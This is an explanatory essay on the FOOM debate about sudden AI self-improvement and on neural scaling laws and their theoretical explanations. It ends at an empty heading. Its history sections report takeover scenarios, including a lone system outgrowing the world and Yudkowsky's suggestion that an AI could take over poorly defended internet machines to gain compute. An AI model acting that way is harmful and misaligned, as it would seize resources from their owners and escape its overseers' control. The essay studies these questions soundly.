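# Could AI go FOOM? What power-law scaling says about sudden self-improvement

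## What is FOOM, and why might power-law scaling rule it out?

FOOM is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman level within days to months through recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself or designs its successor, the new system does the same work better, and the cycle repeats. The word imitates the sound of a sudden burst, and many writers use "hard takeoff" or "intelligence explosion" for much the same thing. People have long disputed whether such a cycle could cause such rapid progress. One argument against it is that the errors of learning systems fall slowly and predictably as people give them more computing power and data. If every method of learning must follow this pattern, a self-improving AI would have to follow it too.

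The idea of FOOM predates the term. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

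Good's reasoning leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to build. Almost all of the later debate is about those two quantities. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, a research group on the risks of advanced AI, explained why one might expect the improvements to be large and the build times short. Once an AI is better than its programmers at designing AI, each improvement also makes it better at producing the next one. Human technology has mostly lacked that loop, because better tools have not improved their inventors' brains.

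In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated FOOM on the blog Overcoming Bias. In their collected posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson summarises the claim he disputed, which is that a machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its own hardware, and does so faster as it gets smarter, so a single computer might go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that feeds its ideas back into its own design gets almost nowhere until it passes a threshold, and then it goes FOOM. Hanson drew on economic history. In a later restatement, *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts only three sudden and lasting jumps in the growth of the world's capacities (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and doubts that one new factor, machines able to redesign their own minds, would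 produce a fourth.

People who argue about FOOM often have different events in mind, because the jump's speed, size and locality can vary independently. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a typical range of days, weeks or maybe months, while LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* reserves "soft takeoff" for a rise that lasts years or decades. Size is how far above human ability the AI gets before it stalls. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* argues that an AI could hit hard limits and still be strong enough to dominate society.

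A foom is local if one project pulls away from everyone else, rather than the whole economy speeding up together. Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, includes locality in his definition of foom, which requires one small team's system to outgrow the rest of the world combined within hours to months. He notes that believing a world full of smart machines would grow very fast doesn't count as believing in foom. Speed affects locality, since a slow jump gives others time to notice. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson remarked that a two-year foom visible after one year would leave the world a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that this would still be a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

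The power-law argument is about how fast and how large AI self-improvement can be. If it works, it limits both a small lone project and a global industry.

### Loss, compute and the price of a halving

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train a network by gradient descent. They measure its errors on some data, adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeat. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a network.

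Loss is the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. Some loss will always remain because text is partly random. For example, no model can reliably predict which name a novelist will pick for a minor character. The part of the loss that a better model could remove is called the reducible loss.

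In a power law, multiplying a resource by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), from the Chinese company Baidu's research arm, reported this pattern in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition as training sets grew. For compute, the relation looks like this:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the part of the loss that is pure randomness, and A is a constant that depends on the method. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the reducible part, A × C^(−α), shrinks as compute grows.

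Suppose α is 0.1 and a laboratory wants to halve the reducible loss. It needs a multiple m of its present compute such that m^(−0.1) = 1/2, which gives m = 2^10, or 1,024. So the laboratory must spend about a thousand times as much. With an exponent of 0.2 the multiple is 2^5, only 32. The gap widens with every further halving:

| Halvings of reducible loss | Compute multiple, α = 0.1 | Compute multiple, α = 0.2 |
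|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 2 | about 1 million | 1,024 |
| 3 | about 1 billion | 32,768 |

*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares two published fits for language models, with exponents of roughly 0.05 and 0.15. The lower exponent is more realistic.

The argument depends on the difference between two ways of improving a learning method. One is a constant-factor gain, which makes the method a fixed number of times more efficient at every scale. If a new training trick makes the method ten times more efficient, the laboratory gets the loss that would otherwise have required ten times the compute. With α at 0.1, that lowers the reducible loss by about 21 percent. Each halving of the reducible loss still takes 1,024 times as much compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, the trick shifts the line sideways without changing its slope.

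A better exponent makes the line steeper. Suppose two methods start with the same loss, but one has an exponent of 0.1 and the other 0.2. The better method needs 32 times less compute to halve the loss once, about 1,000 times less to halve it twice, and about 33,000 times less to halve it three times. The advantage keeps growing for as long as the power laws hold, so an AI that discovered such a method would gain far more than it would from a faster version of the old one.

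### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case against FOOM runs as follows.

1. **Machine learning improves as a power law with a small exponent.** Each further halving of the reducible loss therefore costs a large multiple of the compute that the last one took.

2. **No method has a better exponent.** In technical terms, the best present methods are asymptotically optimal, meaning that no other method can beat their exponent once resources are large. Computer science has well-known results of this kind. Any program that sorts a list of n items by comparing them in pairs needs, in the worst case, on the order of n × log n comparisons. A good programmer can make the program run several times faster, but nobody will ever find a comparison sort that beats that rate of growth, and neither will a superintelligence.

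3. **The remaining constant-factor gains are too small or too slow to run away.** *Why AI may not foom* gives the simplest reason: a program that is already 25 percent efficient can double its efficiency twice, and then the work is over. Even where more room exists, finding each gain takes time, and the easy gains tend to come first.

4. **Compute and data grow slowly because they are physical.** More compute means more chips, and so more factories and more electricity. Fresh data about the world arrives no faster than people or instruments can collect it.

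If all four hold, even a brilliant AI researcher is bound by the same scaling line as the human researchers before it. It can shift the line sideways by a limited amount, but after that it can only move along the line, as fast as construction and power supply allow. AI would keep improving, perhaps faster than before, but it would not go from human level to vastly superhuman level in a few months.

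The reasoning also treats loss as a stand-in for ability. Halving the reducible loss takes a thousand times the resources, but FOOM is a claim about what an AI can do, so we can conclude little from that figure until we know how much halving the loss improves the AI's abilities.

There are two main ways to resist this argument. One is to deny that present methods have the best possible exponent. Training large neural networks by gradient descent is one paradigm, and an undiscovered one might learn far better. It might follow a steeper power law, or no power law at all over the range that matters. Good left room for this in 1965. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles later machines would use once ultraintelligent machines were designing them. Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team reaches superintelligence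 with very little compute, needs something like this, because on today's curve so little compute would produce only a weak model.

The other objection accepts the exponent but denies that constant-factor improvements are too small or too slow to produce FOOM. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Ten doublings of efficiency multiply effective compute by 1,024, which halves the reducible loss at an exponent of 0.1 without any new chips. That halving takes a decade if each doubling takes a year, but only a month if AI systems do the research, get better at it as they go, and double efficiency every three days. So a small exponent does not rule out FOOM by itself. A defender of the argument also has to show that the doublings run out early, or that each one takes too much longer than the last.

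### How the argument took shape

The worry about diminishing returns predates the measurements. In a June 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky wrote that people often asked him what would happen if an AI needed exponentially more self-rewriting for each linear improvement. He replied that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on the human lineage and had not needed exponentially more time for each step up in intelligence.

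That December, Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* considered a less favourable case, in which 10,000 times the computing power makes an AI only ten times faster at finding improvements. This is a power law with an exponent of one quarter. Yudkowsky still called it "quite a speedup". He also questioned whether the computing power available to a single AI has to grow slowly, since the AI could rent many machines at once or take over poorly defended ones on the internet.

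In 2010, an essay on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, turned the worry into a general rule against foom. Its author observed that adding half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s had felt about as useful as adding 2,048 megabytes two decades later, because each upgrade doubled the memory. Chess programs gained roughly the same number of rating points from every doubling of computing power, and Go programs had recently begun to do the same. The author called this pattern the curve of capability and extended it to software, rockets, science and animal brains. Human evolution was the obvious exception, since a brain about three times larger had let humans dominate the planet. The author argued that apes had been highly developed in everything except symbolic thought, and that AI had no similarly neglected area.

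A reader objected that new algorithms sometimes beat any number of hardware doublings. The reader's example was RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers had published as a challenge. Forecasts based on chip speeds alone suggested that factoring it was centuries away, but researchers used better methods to factor it in 1994.

Under the rule in that essay, each doubling of compute adds a constant gain in ability, whereas under a scaling law it cuts the reducible loss by a constant percentage. The two match if we measure ability by how many times the reducible loss has halved, because each doubling of compute then adds the same amount. With an exponent of 0.1, that amount is a tenth of a halving.

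In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out the pessimistic case, which he called the "intelligence fizzle", more formally, as one of several positions he wanted people to test against evidence. If an amount of cognitive work w produces an improvement of only log(w), then 1,000 units of work produce a gain of about 6.908, using the natural logarithm. Reinvesting that gain raises the work to 1,006.908, whose logarithm is about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. He contrasted this with an explosion, in which an AI reinvests its gains quickly without having to build chip factories first, and he compared the returns in each case to k, the multiplication factor of a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky favoured the explosion, but he had little evidence from machine learning in 2013 and relied heavily on evolution, economics and the history of computing.

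By the end of 2022, researchers had measured scaling laws for large language models. In *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, the neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge (2022) brought these laws into the debate. He observed that the published laws differed in their details but all had the same shape, in which each equal gain takes more compute and data than the last. He took this to mean that k was below 1, and that a rapid takeoff from scaling existing models alone was unlikely. The exponents had also stayed nearly constant over many orders of magnitude, so he saw no particular reason to expect a sudden change just above human level.

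Millidge acknowledged that scaling might carry a model past a threshold that made stronger forms of self-improvement possible, and he was unsure how much a lower loss would help an AI get more compute. Nearly all the measurements came from language models, and he knew of none for planning or for systems that learn by playing against themselves. He thought the evidence was thinnest on AI systems that design better learning algorithms, and he wanted someone to work out the scaling laws for that as soon as possible.

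## What do the measured scaling laws say?

The first premise of the case against FOOM is that machine learning improves as a power law with a small exponent. Researchers have tested this most carefully for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Most of the quoted numbers come from three studies.

In the earliest, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, the Baidu researchers trained models on larger and larger portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time, until the largest held hundreds of times as much data as the smallest. For each portion they searched for the best size of model. With m training examples, the error followed

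error(m) = a × m^(−β)

where β was about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.35 for images. The researchers varied the data and let compute follow, so they reported no range of compute.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a law for compute itself. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When they divided compute in the best way between model size and training, the loss followed

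L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. It has no term for the randomness of text. The researchers knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods compared models at nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, which is a 500-fold range. Another fitted a formula to the final losses:

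L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, set by the randomness of text. The next term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the last is the extra loss from having finite data.

The two language studies reached different conclusions about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's fit implies a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann's implies increasing both by about the same factor. To test this, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and clearly outperformed Gopher, so people now call Hoffmann's formula the Chinchilla scaling law.

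Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* by recovering 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and refitting them. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, and their floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69.

### What ten times the compute buys

The Chinchilla formula implies a scaling law for compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less data. When model size and data are balanced to minimize loss, both extra-loss terms fall as the same power of compute. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that the exponent is αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents for N and D. It is 0.155 for the original fit and 0.178 for the corrected one.

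Both values of Chinchilla's exponent apply only to the reducible loss, while Kaplan's 0.050 applies to the whole loss. They aren't directly comparable, even though Chinchilla's look three times better.

| Fit | What shrinks | Fall from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | 11% | about 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss above 1.69 | 30% | about 90 times |
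| Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss above 1.82 | 34% | about 50 times |

Converting the Chinchilla figures to total loss makes the comparison fairer, and the improvement from ten times more compute then depends on the starting point. On the corrected fit, going from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^19 operations lowers total loss from about 3.04 to 2.63, or 13.5 percent. Starting from Chinchilla's own budget of about 6 × 10^23 operations, the same tenfold increase lowers it only from about 1.97 to 1.92, or 2.7 percent. So a law with no floor can look right for small models and still greatly overestimate the gains for large ones.

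*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) confirmed that most of the disagreement comes from the method of analysis. Pearce and Song generated artificial data from the Chinchilla formula, restricted it to Kaplan's small models, left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, as Kaplan had, and fitted a curve with no floor. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, compared with Kaplan's 0.057 before an adjustment for batch size.

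The exponents of roughly 0.05 and 0.15 in *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* match these two fits, so neither is a more realistic estimate of the other. The argument against FOOM is about reducible loss, so the Chinchilla figures are the relevant ones. With those figures, halving the reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times the compute, far less than the 1,024 times in the earlier example with α at 0.1. Three halvings still take more than 100,000 times the compute.

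The floor is the value that makes the curve fit best, and nobody has measured it directly. When a model's loss is close to the floor, a small change in the floor greatly changes the estimate of how much reducible loss is left. Chinchilla had about 0.23 left by the original formula, but about 0.16 by the corrected one.

### How far the curves extrapolate

Scaling laws fitted to small models have in some cases accurately predicted the loss of much larger ones. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models and tested it on five larger ones, which used up to 113 times the compute of any model in the fit. Every prediction was within 0.7 percent of the measured loss.

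Other tests went less well. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to cheap training runs and used them to predict 112 expensive ones. The Chinchilla formula did worst where model size and data were best balanced, with an average error of about 3.5 percent. At Chinchilla's scale, that error is larger than the improvement from using ten times the compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found many scaling estimates hard to reproduce and estimates from small models unreliable.

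Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their scaling laws eventually contradict each other. Their recipe increases data slowly as compute grows, so at around 10^4 petaflop-days (about 10^24 operations) the compute law gives a lower loss than the data law allows. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's compute budget was already close to it. The Chinchilla formula avoids the contradiction because its compute law follows from its terms for parameters and data.

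Curves can also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues found that straight lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results had different slopes, and they left this curvature out of their main analysis. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposed a formula for such cases that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is the resource. When x is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The number f sets how gradual the change is, and c₁ can be positive or negative, so the curve can get steeper or flatter. With enough bends, a formula like this can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. The evidence for this formula is that it usually needs only a few bends and often extrapolates well.

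In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to several resources at once, such as parameters, data and training steps. Compared with simpler formulas and cut-down versions of itself, the extended formula gave the best extrapolations on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. They also tried it on a puzzle in which a network must find which 4 of 40 input bits determine the answer. Networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improve quickly, yet the formula predicted the later part of the curve.

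The prediction worked only when the data came close enough to the bend. Caballero and colleagues simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many training runs, and still could not extrapolate past a bend that was too far away. This weakens confident forecasts on both sides of the FOOM debate, because a smooth trend at today's scales can't rule out either a steeper stretch or a plateau much further on.

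### Reinforcement learning and thinking for longer

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining. The model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. The usual measure of performance is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which can't exceed 1.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on measuring how it grows. They found that an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fitted more reliably than a power law:

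R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, the curve closely predicted the result at 100,000, though that is only a factor of two more compute.

When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid behaves like a power law. The remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), just as reducible loss shrinks towards its floor. In the middle of the curve, the pass rate rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used this logarithmic approximation because its runs were too short to locate the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two forms and found that both fitted extremely well.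 Both also predicted mathematics results reliably at up to twice the compute, but coding and planning results varied more. We therefore can't tell from present data which curve is right over a long range.

The ceiling also depends on the method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision. Many other changes only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Model size also matters. In the same experiments, a much larger model surpassed a smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Such a ceiling applies to one model on one set of problems under one training recipe, and an AI doing AI research could change all three.

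Developers can also spend more compute when the model answers a question. One way is to let it try many times. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the pattern that earlier studies found:

−log(pass@k) ≈ u × k^(−v)

Here pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, and u and v are constants. This is a power law in the number of attempts. It assumes that someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer-checked proof but hard for a research plan.

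Another way is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. A common rule of thumb, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states as a formula, is that accuracy depends on the logarithm of the compute used to answer, so each doubling of compute adds a similar amount at best. More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models had 32 billion parameters, so the peak may be different for today's best models.

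The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared these two kinds of scaling using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning model o1. He found that using ten times the RL compute improved performance about as much as using three times the answering compute. A gain that took 100 times the answering compute took 10,000 times the RL compute. But a developer pays for training once and for answering compute on every query, as *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. An AI research project that runs millions of queries therefore has less money to spend on training the next model.

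### Scales and methods nobody has tried

A fitted scaling law is most reliable near the data used to fit it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that even if the power law is correct, a small error in the exponent makes the forecast error grow with each further tenfold increase in scale. Changing the training data or the optimisation method can produce a different curve altogether. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems.

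The laws also leave out time. They relate loss to compute but don't describe how quickly compute becomes available or cheaper. Lu adds time by assuming a fixed yearly budget of energy and hardware whose efficiency keeps doubling. With the exponent held at 0.063, his formula implies that the reducible loss would fall by 25 percent over ten years if efficiency doubles every two years, and by 57 percent if it doubles every six months.

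Above all, these measurements cannot show that the exponent is the best possible, which is the second premise of the argument. Every curve here describes neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so we can't use the fitted laws to predict how a different kind of learner would scale. The researchers who measured the exponents did not regard them as final. Hoffmann and colleagues urged others to find training methods that increase them. The Baidu team had found nothing that changed the exponent, but noted that theory predicted a data exponent of 0.5 or 1 in simple settings. At the exponent they measured for predicting words, halving the error takes nearly 40,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much at 0.5.

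## Why do neural networks improve by power laws?

The low exponents in the measured scaling laws could come from the data or from the networks. An AI that redesigns the network might speed up this slow improvement if the exponents come from the network, but not if they come from the data. Researchers have built theories of both kinds, and each kind fits some of the measurements.

### A long tail of rare patterns

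A review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), calls the data explanation a leading hypothesis. This explanation starts from the fact that some patterns in data are far more useful than others. Grammar helps a model predict almost every sentence, while the boiling point of bromine helps with very few. We can call each pattern a feature and rank the features by how much each one lowers the loss.

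Suppose the feature at rank i lowers the loss by an amount proportional to i^−(1+a), where a is a positive number. A model that has learned the top n features still has the loss from all the others:

remaining loss ∝ (n+1)^−(1+a) + (n+2)^−(1+a) + (n+3)^−(1+a) + …

When n is large, this sum is close to the area under the curve x^−(1+a) from n onwards, which is

n^−a / a

So the reducible loss falls as a power law in the number of features, with exponent a.

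A law for compute or data also depends on the number of features, n, that a model learns from an amount R of that resource. In the simplest case n = k × R, and the loss is proportional to k^−a × R^−a. A more efficient learner has a larger k, which lowers the loss by a constant factor. But if n grows as R^q, the exponent is a × q, and a learner with a higher q has a steeper curve. The data explanation therefore supports the second premise of the case against FOOM, that no method has a better exponent, only if no learner can raise q.

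In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues worked out the derivation for linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of fixed features. A feature's importance in these models is how much the data vary along it, and the spectrum is the ranked list of these values. On images of handwritten digits, the spectrum followed a power law, and its exponent matched the scaling exponents for both parameters and data.

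Natural data plausibly have such a ranking because broad distinctions keep splitting into finer ones. Animals divide into groups, groups into species and species into breeds. Finer distinctions each matter in fewer sentences, but they are much more numerous. If their number grows almost fast enough to make up for the lower value of each one, there is always more detail to learn. Similarly, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law.

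Power-law frequencies alone aren't enough to explain power-law improvement. In a dataset of tosses from many coins with very different biases, the frequencies of the outcomes could resemble Zipf's law, but a learner would have nothing left to learn once it had estimated each coin's bias.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same sum to what networks learn. It proposes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that a network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size and the parameter exponent is a.

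The exponent for data is different. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. Among D examples, about D × n^−(1+a) involve the quantum at rank n. Setting this equal to τ shows that the rank of the rarest quantum learned grows as D^(1/(1+a)), so the data exponent is a/(1+a). A learner that needed half as many examples of every quantum would reach the same loss with half the data, but the exponent would stay the same. To improve the exponent, it would have to need fewer examples for rarer quanta, perhaps by working them out from common ones.

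Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly, following power laws with about the predicted exponents.

The evidence from language is weaker. In Pythia, a family of openly released language models, the parameter exponent was 0.083, which implies that the frequency of quanta falls with rank as a power of −1.083. The researchers grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by how similarly they would adjust the network's parameters. Group sizes fell with rank as a power of about −1.24, with an uncertainty the researchers put at 0.2 or more. Most individual predictions also improved in several stages as models grew, whereas a prediction that relies on one quantum should improve in a single jump. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption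 was probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts parameter exponents well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a similar mismatch. From its parameter exponent of 0.35, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37.

### The number of ways data can vary

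Another data-based theory uses geometry. A photograph may have millions of pixels, but photographs of one face differ mainly in a few ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. Mathematicians call the set of realistic possibilities a manifold, and its dimension d is the number of independent ways to move within it.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides this manifold into small regions and fits a simple function in each. The scaling law follows in three steps:

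1. With N parameters the network can make about N regions, so the width s of each region is about N^(−1/d).
2. If the network fits a flat surface to a smooth curve in each region, its error is proportional to s².
3. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

The exponent is therefore about 4/d. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so data with many dimensions give small exponents.

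Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks, which let them choose d, and the exponents came out close to 4/d. The match was poorer for language, where the exponent of a GPT-type model implied a dimension of about 53 but they measured at least 90. Their theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, which can be higher if the data have some simple structure. However, this means the theory can't predict the exact exponent for language. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah noted that results from student and teacher networks might not carry over to real tasks, though he thought the less tidy results from realistic data also supported the theory.

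The geometric theory and the spectrum derivation are closely related. Bahri and colleagues showed that in linear models with smooth features, importance must fall with rank at least as fast as i^−(1+t/d), where t measures smoothness. When it falls at that minimum rate, a equals t/d, so more dimensions mean a smaller exponent.

They also found that merging the categories of an image-recognition task into broader ones had no visible effect on the data exponent, but adding noise to the images had a strong effect. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the labels. The learner mattered too, since features that a network had learned scaled noticeably better than random ones. This is consistent with Sharma and Kaplan's theory, in which a network that represents the same data with fewer dimensions would have a better exponent.

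### Predicting the exponent from text alone

The most direct evidence for the data explanation comes from a prediction with no adjustable numbers. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured two properties of a text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which follows n^−β. The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as a reader sees more preceding tokens. The gap above that floor shrinks as n^−γ, where n is now the number of preceding tokens seen.

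A model trained on P tokens can't distinguish a real correlation from chance if the correlation is weaker than about 1/√P. It can therefore use context only up to the distance where n^−β equals P^(−1/2), which is P^(1/(2β)). Putting that distance into the second law gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of simple AI-written stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Loss curves from newly trained transformers matched both predictions, within the uncertainty, over most of the range tested.

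The experiments were small, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models handle more than 100,000. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail at this and to have much worse exponents. They also point to an artificial language on which a convolutional network learned from data more efficiently than transformers, so they leave open the possibility that an undiscovered class of learners has larger exponents on natural language too.

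The loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't contain one. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A program that counted how often the walks moved from each point to each other point would have a data exponent of 1, so the transformer's data exponent was not the best possible on this very simple problem.

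The data still affected the parameter exponent, which changed steadily as Barkeshli and colleagues replaced real text with increasingly simple imitations. The data exponent, however, stayed near 0.5.

### Exponents that come from the network

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a cause inside the network. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. In the models the paper discusses, m is at most a few thousand, but the model must represent more than 50,000 tokens and many more abstract concepts. It gives them overlapping directions in the same space, which researchers call superposition. When many directions spread evenly through m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. The overlaps cause errors, so the part of the loss they cause falls as 1/m.

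In a small artificial network with weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m across a wide range of frequency patterns, although very steep ones changed the exponent. Four families of open language models also fitted the 1/m law. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the supporting measurements come from the models' output layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

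Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined this with two further mechanisms. They argue that the layers of a network make similar corrections and average out one another's errors, so part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. They trace the data exponent to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As its predictions become more confident, the training signal fades, and the loss falls as the cube root of training time. With one pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D, which gives

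L = L₀ + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/D^(1/3)

Here L₀ is the randomness of the text, and the other constants depend on the data and the design. A network of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and the first two terms fall as N^(−1/3). When N and D both grow as the square root of compute C, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

An exponent of 1/6, about 0.167, falls between the 0.155 and 0.178 that follow from the original and corrected Chinchilla fits. This close match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the theorists already knew the Chinchilla exponents and had set out to explain them. Liu and Gore also suggest that their theory and Cagnetta's could both hold, since the statistics of language may set the exponent early in training, when predictions are still vague, and softmax may set it later.

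In their theory, different data and most design changes alter only the constants, but a deeper change could alter the exponent. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu considers a network whose layers each do a different job, so that the loss falls exponentially with depth. This would raise the compute exponent to 1/5. If the network could also avoid the softmax slowdown, perhaps by choosing a group of likely words before choosing one of them, the exponent would reach 1/2, and halving the reducible loss would take 4 times the compute instead of 64. This is Liu's most optimistic scenario, and it depends on a method of avoiding the slowdown that Liu is less confident about.

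### How exponential progress can look like a power law

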